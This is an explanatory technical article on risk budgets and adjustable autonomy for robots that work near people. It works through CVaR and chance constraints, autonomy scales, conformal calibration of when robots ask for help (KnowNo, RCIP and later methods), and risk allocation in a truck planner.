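# Risk limits and adjustable autonomy for robots that work alongside people

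## Risk budgets, autonomy levels and ways of checking them

Robots that work alongside people, such as arms on assembly lines, carts in hospital corridors and helpers in private homes, share a space with them and often a task. Fences keep most traditional industrial robots apart from staff. A robot without a fence can strike, cut or trap somebody, and it can also get the job wrong. Its designers therefore have to decide how much harm or error it may cause, and when it acts alone and when a person decides. These questions are connected because a robot that is close to its limit can often stay within it by passing a decision to a person, which takes that person's time and attention.

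When a robot arm and a person empty a dishwasher together, the robot might hand each item, including knives, to the person, who puts it away. A hazard is anything that could cause injury or damage, such as a knife blade, the moving arm or a loose grip on a glass. Harm is the injury or damage itself, such as a cut palm. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, so a rare deep cut and a frequent scratch may carry similar risk. A risk budget is the most risk the designers allow the robot, written as an upper limit on a specified loss over a specified exposure.

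### What a usable budget states

An engineer cannot test an instruction that the robot "must be safe". A usable risk budget for the knives might allow at most one handover in 1,000, on average, to break the person's skin, with the designers 95% confident that this limit holds. The budget would apply to adults who are facing the robot in ordinary room light. In any other case, the robot would lay the knife on the counter and draw back.

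The loss in this budget is broken skin. Putting a plate in the wrong cupboard is a different loss and needs its own budget, because a robot can handle people gently and still sort crockery badly. Some losses are yes-or-no events, while others have a size, such as the force of the gripper on a hand.

The exposure unit, meaning what the risk is counted over, is one handover. It is easy to overlook, but the same risk gives very different figures in different units. With 20 knife handovers a day, and assuming they are independent, one cut per 1,000 handovers gives roughly a 2% chance of a cut each day and about seven cuts a year. A manufacturer could print the per-handover figure on the box while a hospital quoted the yearly one for the same robot.

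The bound is a claim about the robot, and the confidence is a separate measure of how strongly the evidence supports that claim. A robot that cuts people twice as often as the budget permits still has about a 13% chance of completing 1,000 test handovers without cutting anyone, so a clean record of that length is weaker evidence of meeting the budget than it may seem.

The conditions in which a robot is tested may also differ from those in which it works. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways to measure rare and severe losses, describes a rescue robot that has only an uncertain map of its surroundings. Its designers may shrink the area that the robot treats as passable by a margin taken from past experiments, but those experiments may not resemble a real disaster. If the margin is too thin, the robot gets stuck, and if it is too thick, the robot wastes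 time looking for another route while a victim waits. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the kitchen, where designers learn little from tests with attentive adults about a child who reaches in from the side.

Finally, a budget has to specify what the robot does when it cannot meet the bound. Laying the knife down works because a knife on a counter is fairly harmless. Stopping is a poor fallback for a robot supporting somebody's weight on the stairs. If the fallback is to ask a person, that person has to be there and ready to answer.

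### Three ways to state the bound

Suppose two robots are candidates for the kitchen job, and somebody has scored injuries on one scale, with a shallow cut at 10 units and a severed tendon at 100. The scores are a matter of judgement, and so is any comparison based on them. On each task, robot A has a 1% chance of causing 10 units of harm, and robot B has a 0.1% chance of causing 100. Neither causes any other harm.

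The expected loss is the average loss per task, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For A this is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and for B it is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, so a budget set in expected loss would allow both robots or neither. Yet over 10,000 tasks A would cause about a hundred shallow cuts and B about ten severed tendons, and a household might care about the difference.

A chance constraint is a requirement that the probability of a bad event stay below a set number. If the event is "any harm at all" and the number is 0.5%, B passes and A fails. As Akella and colleagues point out, a probability is itself an average of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. A severed tendon and a scratch both count as 1 here, so severity has no effect on the result. The result therefore depends heavily on how the event is defined. If the designers redefine it as harm above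 50 units and set the limit at 0.05%, A passes because it never causes that much harm, and B fails because it does so on 0.1% of tasks.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which roboticists borrowed from finance, is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst 0.1% of tasks, A's CVaR is 10, because every one of those tasks ends in a shallow cut, and B's is 100, so A has the lower risk at this level.

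The formal definition that Akella and colleagues give is worth working through, because the informal one can go badly wrong on an example like this. Write β for the worst fraction and X for the loss. Then

CVaR_β(X) = the smallest value, over all numbers z, of z + E[max(0, X − z)] / β

where E stands for the average. The number z is a trial threshold, and the second term adds the average overshoot beyond it, scaled up by 1/β. For B with β = 0.001, any z between 0 and 100 gives z + 0.001 × (100 − z) / 0.001, which is always 100. For A, a z between 0 and 10 gives z + 0.01 × (10 − z) / 0.001, or 100 − 9z. That is smallest at z = 10, where it equals 10.

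The survey also gives a more intuitive interpretation, which is the average of all outcomes at or above the value at risk (VaR). The VaR is the lowest loss that at least a fraction 1 − β of outcomes do not exceed. This average agrees with the formula when losses vary smoothly, but Robot B's losses jump from 0 to 100. Exactly 99.9% of its tasks cause no harm, so its VaR at the 0.1% level is zero, and every task has a loss at or above zero. The average is therefore 0.1 instead of 100, which is a thousand times too low. Losses from injuries often jump in this way, so the formula is safer to use.

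| Way of stating the loss | Robot A | Robot B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per task | 0.1 | 0.1 | neither |
| Chance of any harm, ceiling 0.5% | 1% (fails) | 0.1% (passes) | B |
| Chance of harm above 50 units, ceiling 0.05% | 0% (passes) | 0.1% (fails) | A |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% of tasks | 10 | 100 | A |
| CVaR, worst 0.5% of tasks | 10 | 20 | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% of tasks | 10 | 10 | neither |

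The last rows show that CVaR still depends on what fraction of the worst tasks, β, the designers choose to consider. B's disasters affect its CVaR most when β is small, because a larger β averages them with harmless tasks. At β = 1, CVaR equals the expected loss. As β approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss, and designing for that is a different approach. Akella and colleagues argue that a robot planning for the worst case may find no acceptable path through rubble, while one planning for the average may walk into danger that ends its mission. They present measures such as CVaR as a middle course.

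CVaR also handles combined risks better than value at risk does. Suppose two copies of robot A work independently in the same kitchen, under a ceiling of 1% on the chance of any harm. Each copy meets the ceiling exactly, but when both do a task, the chance of some harm is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. At the 1% level, value at risk is 0 for each robot but 10 for the pair, which is more than the sum of the separate risks. The CVaR of combined risks never exceeds the sum of their separate CVaRs. Here, at the same level, it is 10 for each robot and about 10.1 for the pair, well under the sum of 20. This property is called subadditivity, and it is one of four conditions for a "coherent" risk measure. Value at risk lacks it, which Akella and colleagues consider a real limitation wherever engineers must assess several risks jointly, as they must when a planner splits one budget over a whole trip.

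If the loss is the shortfall from a required clearance, so that anything above zero is a violation, then keeping CVaR at or below zero also satisfies the chance constraint, because it guarantees that violations have a probability of at most β. The reverse does not hold. Enforcing CVaR makes the robot more cautious than the chance constraint alone would. It also requires more evidence, since estimating the average of the worst 0.1% of tasks takes data on events that occur once in a thousand tasks.

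### Autonomy levels and what one number hides

An autonomy level describes how much of the sensing, deciding and acting a robot does without a person, including deciding how to hand over the knife. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and set out a ten-step scale of autonomy in which each step up needs less human intervention. The steps include teleoperation, in which a person steers the machine from a distance, and supervisory control, in which the machine runs by itself and a remote operator steps in now and then.

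Beer, Fisk and Rogers later built a framework specifically for robots, also with ten levels. They divide any task into sensing, planning and acting, and for each level they list what the person and the robot do in each part. At the level they call batch processing, both the person and the robot watch the surroundings, the person sets the goals and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out.

A single number for autonomy doesn't show which function the machine has taken over. One version of the kitchen robot could watch the dishwasher with a camera, work out where each item belongs and tell the person, who does all the lifting. Another could do no sensing or planning and only move its arm where the person directs it. Someone could defend placing both around the middle of a ten-step scale, but only the second can cut anybody.

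Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, met this objection by grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A system can therefore have a high level of automation for one function and a low level for another. Sheridan had also co-written the original scale, so he was partly correcting his own earlier work. An experiment reported at about the same time, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), supports the split. It compared several ways of dividing a simulated control task between an operator and a computer, and the effects on the operator differed with the function that the computer took over.

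For most purposes, it is enough to rate sensing, deciding and acting separately. The camera-only robot rates high on sensing and deciding and zero on acting, while the obedient arm is the reverse. Separate ratings also fit a risk budget better, because an engineer can ask which of the three causes a loss. Mistaking a knife for a spoon is a failure of sensing, and squeezing a hand is a failure of acting. Single scales are still used, as in the SAE standard for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

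A one-dimensional scale of autonomy implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024) collects several objections to this idea. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that more autonomy does not necessarily reduce the need for human control, and that it tends to create new and demanding work for operators. Shneiderman proposes separate axes for human control and automation, so that a system can be high on both. Endsley's objection poses the most difficulty for anyone writing a risk budget. She argues that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over when they must. A budget whose fallback is to hand control to the person therefore depends on an ability that reliable automation weakens.

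### Who may change the level

A robot's autonomy level can change during use. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers from 2010 to 2021 on such robots and sorted the designs by who can start a change. Under human initiative, only the operator can change the level. The robot may request a change, for instance when it predicts that it is likely to fail, but the operator can refuse. Under system initiative, software changes the level automatically. Mixed initiative allows both.

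The terminology is inconsistent. Thirty of the 42 papers define what they mean, and between them they use six terms. Some writers use "adjustable autonomy" only for changes started by the operator and "adaptive autonomy" only for those started by the robot, while others treat the terms as interchangeable. The chairs of a 1999 symposium on the subject used "adjustable autonomy" for both kinds of change. This broad sense suits risk limits best, because a single budget may need both. For example, the kitchen robot lowers its own autonomy when it loses sight of the person's hand and puts the knife down, and the person lowers the robot's autonomy by saying "leave the knives to me".

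Designers can assign an autonomy level to each part of a task beforehand, so that a robot handles plates alone but needs approval to handle knives. Alternatively, they can let the level change while the robot works, depending on the task, the operator's state, a fault in the robot or a change in the surroundings. Reinmund and colleagues see fixed assignments as useful where safety or regulation restricts what a robot may do alone, but rigid when something unforeseen happens. Fixed assignments are also easier to check, since there are fewer combinations of person, robot and level to examine.

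### Four kinds of check

How far a risk budget can be trusted depends on the evidence that the robot keeps to it. One source of evidence is a proof about a mathematical model. Engineers model the robot, its surroundings and the person's possible actions, and state a property such as "the arm never moves while a hand is on the blade". Model checking then automatically searches all the model's behaviours for a violation, and can find sequences of events that testers might miss. The proof does not cover anything the model leaves out, including human behaviour that the engineers did not describe.

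In statistical testing, the team runs the robot on many sampled cases, counts the failures and calculates which failure rates are plausible given that count. To support a bound of one cut in 1,000 handovers with 95% confidence, the team needs about 3,000 independent handovers without a cut, because a robot exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of completing them all without one. A related approach uses a calibration set, recorded cases that the developers hold back from training, to set the threshold at which the robot acts or asks. Both methods give results that apply only to cases resembling the sample.

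Some limits are physical quantities, so the obvious way to check them is to measure. An engineer can put a force sensor where a person's hand would be and let the arm run into it, or time how long the arm takes to stop. Force and distance limits for factory arms depend on measurements like these. A reading is strong evidence, but only for the arm, tool and speed tested, so a heavier pan in the gripper requires a new measurement.

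The remaining check is a runtime monitor, which watches the robot while it works and intervenes when a limit is about to be broken. Akella and colleagues mention systems that override the existing controller when they detect an extreme hazard. A monitor can catch situations that neither the model nor the test sample included, provided that its sensors register them and it acts in time. The monitor can also fail, for example when a camera fogs or a circuit breaks, so it needs its own limit, usually on the hourly rate of failures that leave the person unprotected.

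## A sorting robot with limits on both its errors and its questions

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) introduces Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), which uses a calibration set to decide when a robot should act and when it should ask. The paper tests RCIP on a robot arm that helps a person sort household objects into bins. The loss is a wrong placement, which takes some tidying up but injures nobody. RCIP limits both how often the robot gets a task wrong and how often it interrupts the person with a question.

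### One carrot and two bins

In the main example, a person has begun to fill three bins, one with vegetables, one with children's toys and one with assorted orange things. The person knows the rule for each bin, but the robot has to infer it from the contents. A toy crab is easy to place, but a carrot could go with the vegetables or the orange things, and the contents don't show which the person would prefer.

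Lidard and colleagues call each possible preference an intent. To score the intents, the robot photographs the bins and the carrot. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, describes them and suggests what rule each bin might follow. GPT-3.5, a text-only model, then answers a multiple-choice question about where the carrot belongs, with the three bins and "not sure" as the choices. The probability the model gives each choice becomes that choice's score.

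Suppose the scores are 0.55 for vegetables, 0.38 for orange things, 0.04 for toys and 0.03 for "not sure". With a threshold of 0.3, two placements remain, and the robot asks the person which one is right. With a threshold of 0.5, only the vegetable bin remains, and the robot puts the carrot there without asking. With a threshold of 0.6, nothing remains, and RCIP counts the task as failed.

RCIP compares actions rather than intents because a robot doesn't always need to know what a person wants. If someone may want soup or crackers, and both are on the same shelf, a robot accompanying them can take the same route either way. RCIP adds up the scores of all intents that lead to the same action, which avoids a needless question. Adding the scores makes no difference in the sorting task, because each intent has its own bin.

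The designers can also adjust the temperature, a number that controls how far apart the scores are. Lowering it widens the top choice's lead. Calibration therefore has to find a threshold and a temperature that together keep the robot within its limits.

### KnowNo and conformal prediction

RCIP extends an earlier system, KnowNo, which researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores each option's letter label. It scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

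KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which needs a calibration set with known right answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases. For each case, they subtract the model's score for the right option from 1, so a high result means the model did badly. They then sort the results from low to high. For a target success rate of 85%, they multiply 401 by 0.85 and round up, which gives 341. The threshold is 1 minus the 341st result. In at least 341 of the 400 cases, the right option scores at or above this threshold.

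This works for new cases because a new case from the same source as the recorded ones is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of being among the first 341, in which case its right option reaches the threshold. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but many options will then reach the threshold and the robot will ask about nearly everything.

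The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have collected, and an unlucky set could give less. Ren and colleagues therefore tighten the threshold until they can be 99% confident that the set they have gives at least 85%. With 400 cases, they must calibrate for a miss rate of about 11% to guarantee, at that confidence, a rate of at most 15%.

The robot acts when one option remains and asks the person to choose when several do. If the person always picks the right option when it is offered, the robot can fail only when that option is missing, so the bound on how often it is missing also bounds how often tasks fail. Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods they compared it with. Conformal prediction can also be used around people in other ways, for example to bound where a person's body will be a moment later.

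KnowNo does not limit how many questions the robot asks. It keeps the list of remaining options short on average if the scores are close to true probabilities. But a person has to stop and answer whether the list has two options or five. Lidard and colleagues therefore made the help rate, the share of cases in which more than one action remains, a second risk with its own budget.

### Calibration as a hypothesis test

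RCIP adjusts both the threshold and the temperature to control two risks, whereas ordinary conformal prediction adjusts one number to control one kind of error. RCIP therefore uses a more general method from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), which works for any loss between 0 and 1. "Risk" here means the expected loss, as in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). RCIP's two losses record whether the right action was missing and whether the robot asked, so each is either 0 or 1.

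For each candidate setting, the engineers assume that its true risk is above the budget, then test that assumption on the calibration set. They compute a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of getting a result at least this good if the setting were over budget. If the p-value is small, they reject the assumption and certify the setting.

With n calibration cases, an observed risk r and a budget α, the formula is

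p = the smaller of exp(−n × h(min(r, α), α)) and e × P(B ≤ nr, rounded up)

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), and B is the number of errors in n independent cases that each go wrong with probability α. (Lidard and colleagues print "max" instead of "min" inside h. That would make the exponential term equal to 1 for every setting within budget, so it is probably a misprint.)

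RCIP uses 500 calibration cases and a 1% limit on the chance of a false certification. With an error budget of 15%, for example, a setting that made errors in 10% of the calibration cases has an exponential term of about 0.004. One that made errors in 12% has a term of about 0.15, so a robot that exceeds the budget could quite easily have produced that result. The binomial terms are lower, at about 0.002 and 0.09, but lead to the same decisions. Only the setting with 10% observed errors passes at 0.01, although both were under the 15% budget in the sample. Because there are only 500 cases, the observed error rate must be well below the budget before the designers can claim that the robot meets it.

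The engineers run the same test on the help rate with its own budget, and a setting has to pass both.

Testing many settings makes it more likely that some over-budget ones will pass by chance. Lidard and colleagues try thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 at five temperatures, or about 5,000 settings. If all of them were over budget and each had a 1% chance of passing by mistake, about 50 could pass. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% by the number of settings. A setting would then need an observed error rate below 8% to pass, so many settings that are within budget would fail.

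RCIP uses fixed-sequence testing instead. In the basic form, engineers order the settings before looking at the calibration data, putting those most likely to pass first. They test each setting at the full 1% level and stop at the first failure. They can certify a bad setting only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 1%. Lidard and colleagues start from several evenly spaced points and divide the 1% equally among them. With 20 starting points, an example given by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the p-value would have to be below 0.0005. The setting with 10% observed errors would then fail too, and the cut-off would be a little over 9%.

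The result is a list of certified settings, and the guarantee covers all of them together. The user can therefore choose any setting on the list, such as the one under which the robot asked questions least often, without weakening the guarantee.

### Why the help limit loosens over several steps

The sorting task has eight objects, and the bins change as they fill, so the cases within a task violate the assumption of independence. KnowNo and RCIP both handle this by treating a whole task as one case, whose score is the lowest that any of its right actions received. If that score reaches the threshold, the scores of all the other right actions do too, so the robot can apply the same threshold one object at a time.

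In the calibration tasks, every earlier step had gone correctly, so once a robot has put the carrot in the wrong bin, it faces a table unlike any in the calibration set, and nothing limits how often it will ask for help from then on. The help budget therefore has to allow for the possibility that the robot also asks for help in every task where it makes a mistake. The error budget is unaffected because it already counts such a task as failed.

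The guaranteed limit on help is therefore the sum of the two budgets. With 15% for errors and 35% for help, Lidard and colleagues can guarantee only that the robot asks in at most 50% of tasks. To guarantee 35%, they would have to calibrate the help rate to 20%. If the user wants questions in at most 10% of tasks and allows errors in 15%, the calibrated help rate would have to be below zero, and no number of calibration cases can certify even a rate of zero.

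Some pairs of budgets can't both be met, even in a single step. Lowering the threshold keeps more actions as options, which means fewer errors and more questions, and raising it does the opposite. Lidard and colleagues examined this in a simulation of two cars that must cross a room through five passages, each too narrow for both. The robot's car doesn't know which passage the other driver has chosen. As they tightened the two budgets, fewer settings passed, until none did. If no setting passes, the designers have to improve the predictor, collect more cases or relax a budget, and it is useful to know this before the robot goes to work.

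### How much help the robots needed

Lidard and colleagues also tested RCIP in a simulated home, where a robot and a person collect a series of objects and the robot has to stay at least a metre from the person. The table gives the results for this task and for sorting with the real arm. The first three methods in the table aim to complete about 85% of tasks correctly. Simple Set adds options from the highest score down until their raw scores add up to a fixed total, Entropy Set asks for help when the scores are too evenly spread, and No Help always takes the highest-scoring option.

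| Method | Navigation: tasks done right | Navigation: tasks with a question | Sorting: tasks done right | Sorting: tasks with a question | Sorting: steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCIP | 86% | 34% | 85% | 95% | 65% |
| KnowNo | 86% | 48% | 85% | 96% | 66% |
| Simple Set | 85% | 48% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy Set | 75% | 7% | 66% | 46% | 6% |
| No Help | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% |

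In navigation, a robot using RCIP succeeds as often as one using KnowNo but asks for help in 34% of tasks instead of 48%, probably because RCIP can adjust the temperature, which KnowNo leaves fixed.

The advantage almost disappears with the real arm. Lidard and colleagues report that RCIP reduced help by 5% of tasks and 35% of steps compared with Simple Set, which asked about every object. Compared with KnowNo, the reduction is one percentage point on each measure. Some of the baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. Entropy Set has a success rate of 45% per step and 66% per task, which is impossible if a task succeeds only when all its steps do.

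When the robot asks a question at 65% of steps, the person answers about five times while it places eight objects. Placing the objects by hand might be less trouble, but Lidard and colleagues count the questions without measuring how long each one takes, so their figures can't show whether it would be.

The robot succeeded in 62% of sorting tasks without help, so to reach 85% it has to rescue 23 tasks in every 100, each with at least one question. A robot that could tell exactly when it was about to go wrong would need help in only 23% of tasks, but the arm needed it in 95%. In navigation, the corresponding figures are 13% and 34%. The scores in the sorting task evidently did a poor job of separating the robot's mistakes from its correct guesses. They came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V, which are now several generations old, so the sorting results reflect older language models more than current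 ones. The calibration procedure would work with any model that supplies scores.

The success rate here also depends on whether it is measured per step or per task. RCIP's success rate in sorting is 98% per step. If errors are independent, its success rate over an eight-step task is about 85% (0.98^8), so it fails roughly one task in seven. The task success rate could be as high as 98% if the errors all fell in the same few tasks, or as low as 84% if no two fell in the same task.

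A success rate per step therefore doesn't determine the success rate per task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make the same point about software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a long series of actions. In runs of up to 50 steps with four models, they found that errors at different steps were linked. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Both findings favour the approach in KnowNo and RCIP, which calibrates on whole tasks and does not assume that the model's confidence is accurate.

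### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. For the arm, the team prepared ten bins with preset sorting rules and drew three at random for each trial. Collecting the calibration data took about eight hours. If a family sorts things by owner, its tasks come from a different source, and the 15% limit would not apply.

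Even within the source, the limit applies to the average failure rate. The robot could meet a 15% budget overall by failing 10% of the time for nine people in ten and 60% of the time for the tenth, who would have good reason to complain.

RCIP also needs a finite list of intents, and the person must be able to put their intent into words. Someone who sorts by feel, or who hasn't decided yet, cannot usefully answer the robot's question.

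The assumption that people always answer correctly matters more as the robot asks more questions. Suppose a person answers 2% of questions wrongly, through distraction or mishearing. With five questions per task, about one task in ten would contain a wrong answer. If these mistakes were independent of the robot's own errors, the failure rate would rise from 15% to about 23%. A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would ask more questions and so receive more wrong answers.

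In the sorting experiment, the arm and the person also had separate workspaces, and neither reached into the other's. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about collisions or contact.

Lidard and colleagues think RCIP's main limitation is that it assumes the arm can carry out the action the robot has chosen. If the robot picks the right bin but drops the carrot on the way, the calibration does not account for that failure. The rest of the task then starts from a situation that the calibration set doesn't cover.

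### Asking for a hand as well as an answer

Two methods from 2026 deal with this limitation. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, gave the robot a third choice. Besides acting or asking what the person means, it can ask the person to take the controls and show it how.

Their robot generates ten possible movements. A learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a model that handles images and text describes the results in words. The same kind of model then scores the descriptions against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction sets the threshold for keeping an option. If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks for a physical correction, which the team later uses to train the robot.

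One instruction in their tests was to put a block in the hole on the side of the user's dominant hand. If all ten movements led to the right-hand hole, an ordinary model would approve one of them without accounting for the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, and how likely each meaning is, before it scores the movements. This made the scores more reliable even before calibration. Prompting the model to reason step by step worked less well, and in many cases the robot asked almost every time.

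On a real arm, people had to intervene in 6% of steps when the robot was putting a cup in a bin and in 5% when it was inserting a block. The rates were 10% and 6% for a method in which a person watches and takes over at will, and 16% and 26% for one in which the robot asks for help whenever several versions of its control program disagree. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as a single step of intervention because it takes less effort than steering the arm. The rates for the method with a watching person probably understate the human effort involved, since they leave out the time spent watching.

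The evidence is thinner than in the earlier work. Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 cases with a target of 85% and did not add KnowNo's correction for an unlucky calibration set. With so few cases, the true figure could easily be around 80%. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, but that is a difference of only three trials out of 20 per condition. The guarantee also depends on the descriptions accurately reflecting what the movements would do.

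In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) used a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements, without a separate list of intents. They added a small network that estimates how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do. When the estimate is above a threshold, the robot asks the expert for the movement itself.

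They calibrate the threshold by running complete tasks in a simulator and counting how many fail. Dropped objects and misunderstood instructions both count as failures, so the failure budget covers the controller too. They use a simpler version of RCIP's statistical test, with the Bonferroni correction. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose the one with the fewest requests for help, rather than setting a second budget for requests. The user gets a setting whenever one can meet the failure budget, but cannot limit how many requests the robot makes.

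Liu and colleagues tested three models on four sets of simulated tasks, with targets between 35% and 80% success. The robots met the target in 11 of the 12 combinations and reached 78.9% against a target of 80% in the other. They asked for help in 14% to 66% of steps.

The team also tested whether the timing of the requests mattered for one of the models. On average, that model completed 62.8% of tasks without help, 65.5% with help at random moments, and 72.0% with the same amount of help at moments chosen by the network, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time.

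The expert in these experiments was another trained program, not a person, and it was far from perfect. In the longest tasks, it supplied two-thirds of the movements for that model, yet the robot still failed more than half the time. Because the team calibrated on complete tasks, the budget allows for the expert's mistakes, which is better than assuming perfect answers. But it allows only for this expert's mistakes, so the team would have to calibrate again if a tired human took over.

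The robot also stores each correction and consults it later, which reduced its requests over time. But each stored correction changes how the robot behaves, so the guarantee no longer holds for the old threshold. Liu and colleagues therefore collect fresh calibration cases after each update and divide the permitted chance of a false certification among the updates. This is quick in a simulator, but RCIP's calibration data took about eight hours to collect on a real arm. At that rate, the owner of a robot that learns every week would have to set aside a working day for each update.

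### Putting a price on a question

The help rate in RCIP is an average over tasks, so the robot may still question a particular person constantly on some days. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead sets a fixed allowance for questions. Its robot assists someone at home over several days, in hourly steps from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. Each question uses up part of the allowance, and once it is gone the robot has to act on its best guess. This limits how much the robot can question the person, but the allowance is most likely to run out when the robot is often uncertain and needs help.

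The robot may ask about the person's general aim or the specific job, and it remembers the answers on later days. He and colleagues tested it with ten simulated people in five simulated homes. Versions that could ask questions generally gave better assistance than versions that could not, but the version that asked most often was not the most efficient. Versions that had learned when to ask achieved strong accuracy with fewer questions.

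To compare them, He and colleagues use clarification utility, which is accuracy divided by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that is right 60% of the time and never asks scores 0.6, as does one that is right 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps. The formula gives every question the same weight, although "which bin?" may take a second to answer and "what are you trying to do?" may take longer.

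This measure can't replace an error budget. For the sorting arm, it gives 0.94 for the robot that never asks and about 0.59 for RCIP, because RCIP raises the share of correct steps only from 94% to 98% but asks a question at 65% of steps. Yet the robot that never asks spoils 38% of its tasks. A household with a firm limit on mistakes would have to rule that robot out first, and use the measure only to compare robots within the limit.

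## A planner that spreads a permitted chance of collision over a trip

A self-driving truck that cannot tell whether an oncoming vehicle will turn across its path has a few seconds at most to decide, and a wrong guess could mean a crash, whereas a sorting robot that is unsure about a carrot can wait for an answer. In *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the company ISEE AI, developed a planner for the truck's situation and tried it on a heavy truck in a trailer yard. The designers set the largest chance of collision they will accept over a trip or a period of driving, and the planner decides how much of it to use at each moment. No person approves the individual decisions, so safety depends on the limit and the calculation behind it.

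### Dividing the limit among the steps

The planner cuts a trip into short steps and estimates the chance of a collision at each one. The chance of at least one collision during the trip is at most the sum of these chances. This rule, known as Boole's inequality or the union bound, holds whether or not the steps are independent. For ten steps with a 0.1% chance each, the limit is 1%. The actual chance is about 0.996% if the steps are independent, and 0.1% if a single fault, such as a misaligned sensor, would cause a collision at all ten steps or at none.

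Suppose a hospital cart is allowed a 1% chance of collision over a trip of ten steps, and its sideways position error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Splitting this chance equally allows 0.1% per step. The error exceeds 3.09 standard deviations in one direction 0.1% of the time, so the planned path must stay about 0.31 m away from anything on that side.

Nine of the steps are in an open corridor, but the tenth passes a parked bed with only 0.28 m to spare, so the planner can't allow the trip if it splits the risk equally. If it cuts the nine open steps to 0.01% each, the margin they require grows to 0.37 m, which the open corridor has room for. Those steps then use 0.09% in total, which leaves 0.91% for the step past the bed, where the required margin shrinks to about 0.24 m. The cart can then pass the bed, and the limit for the trip is still 1%.

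In 2008, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams introduced iterative risk allocation, an algorithm that does this automatically. It starts with some division of the risk and finds the best plan under it. It then moves risk from steps where the plan stays well clear of its limit to steps where the limit constrains the plan, and solves the problem again. Huang and colleagues use a related technique. Their planner adds the chance of collision, multiplied by a weight, to the quantity it minimizes at each step, and then searches for a weight at which the best plan stays within the permitted risk. Most of the risk therefore goes to the steps where it saves the most time.

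Huang and colleagues fix the risk limit before the truck sets off, but a person can also adjust it while the robot works. Ono is the contact for a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, *Risk-Aware Human-Cooperative Planning*, in which operators would give a robot goals and risk limits instead of detailed commands. The robot would choose its own actions within those limits, keep the operators informed of the risk and accept new limits from them. This would be a form of adjustable autonomy in which the operator changes how much risk the robot may take without steering it.

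### Why replanning can break the limit

Working out the best response to everything that might happen on a long trip takes too much computation, so a robot usually plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step, observes the result and plans again. Engineers call this receding-horizon control.

A planner can exceed the risk limit for a trip if it gives each short plan a share of the permitted risk in proportion to the plan's length, so that a plan covering a tenth of the trip may use a tenth of the risk. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan before planning again, and a plan may put its whole share on that step. Because each new plan receives a fresh share, the total risk can reach N times the limit with plans of N steps.

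Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a racing car that has to take two bends with at most a 10% chance of crashing. The car has a 10% chance of crashing on the first bend at 100 mph or on the second at 90 mph, and no chance on either at 70 mph. The best plan within the limit is to take the first bend at 100 and the second at 70. But if the car gets through the first bend, the planner starts again with a new 10% allowance and takes the second at 90. The chance of a crash over both bends is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%.

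Replanning can also make a robot too cautious. To save computation, many planners calculate future risks as if the robot would receive no new observations, which Huang and colleagues compare to moving with closed eyes. The predicted position of another truck becomes more uncertain with every second, until the truck seems to block the whole junction, even though the robot would soon see which way it was turning. A common shortcut is to assume that future observations will be the most likely ones. This makes the robot less cautious, but it underestimates the uncertainty, so the guarantee no longer holds.

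### Keeping account of risk already spent

Huang and colleagues state their limit as an interval risk bound, which covers every period from the start of the trip:

chance of a collision within the first T steps ≤ ρ₀ + δT

The fixed part, ρ₀, suits a single task, such as one turn at a junction. The part that grows with time, δ, suits continuous work, for which a designer might permit a certain chance of collision per million steps. Either part can be zero.

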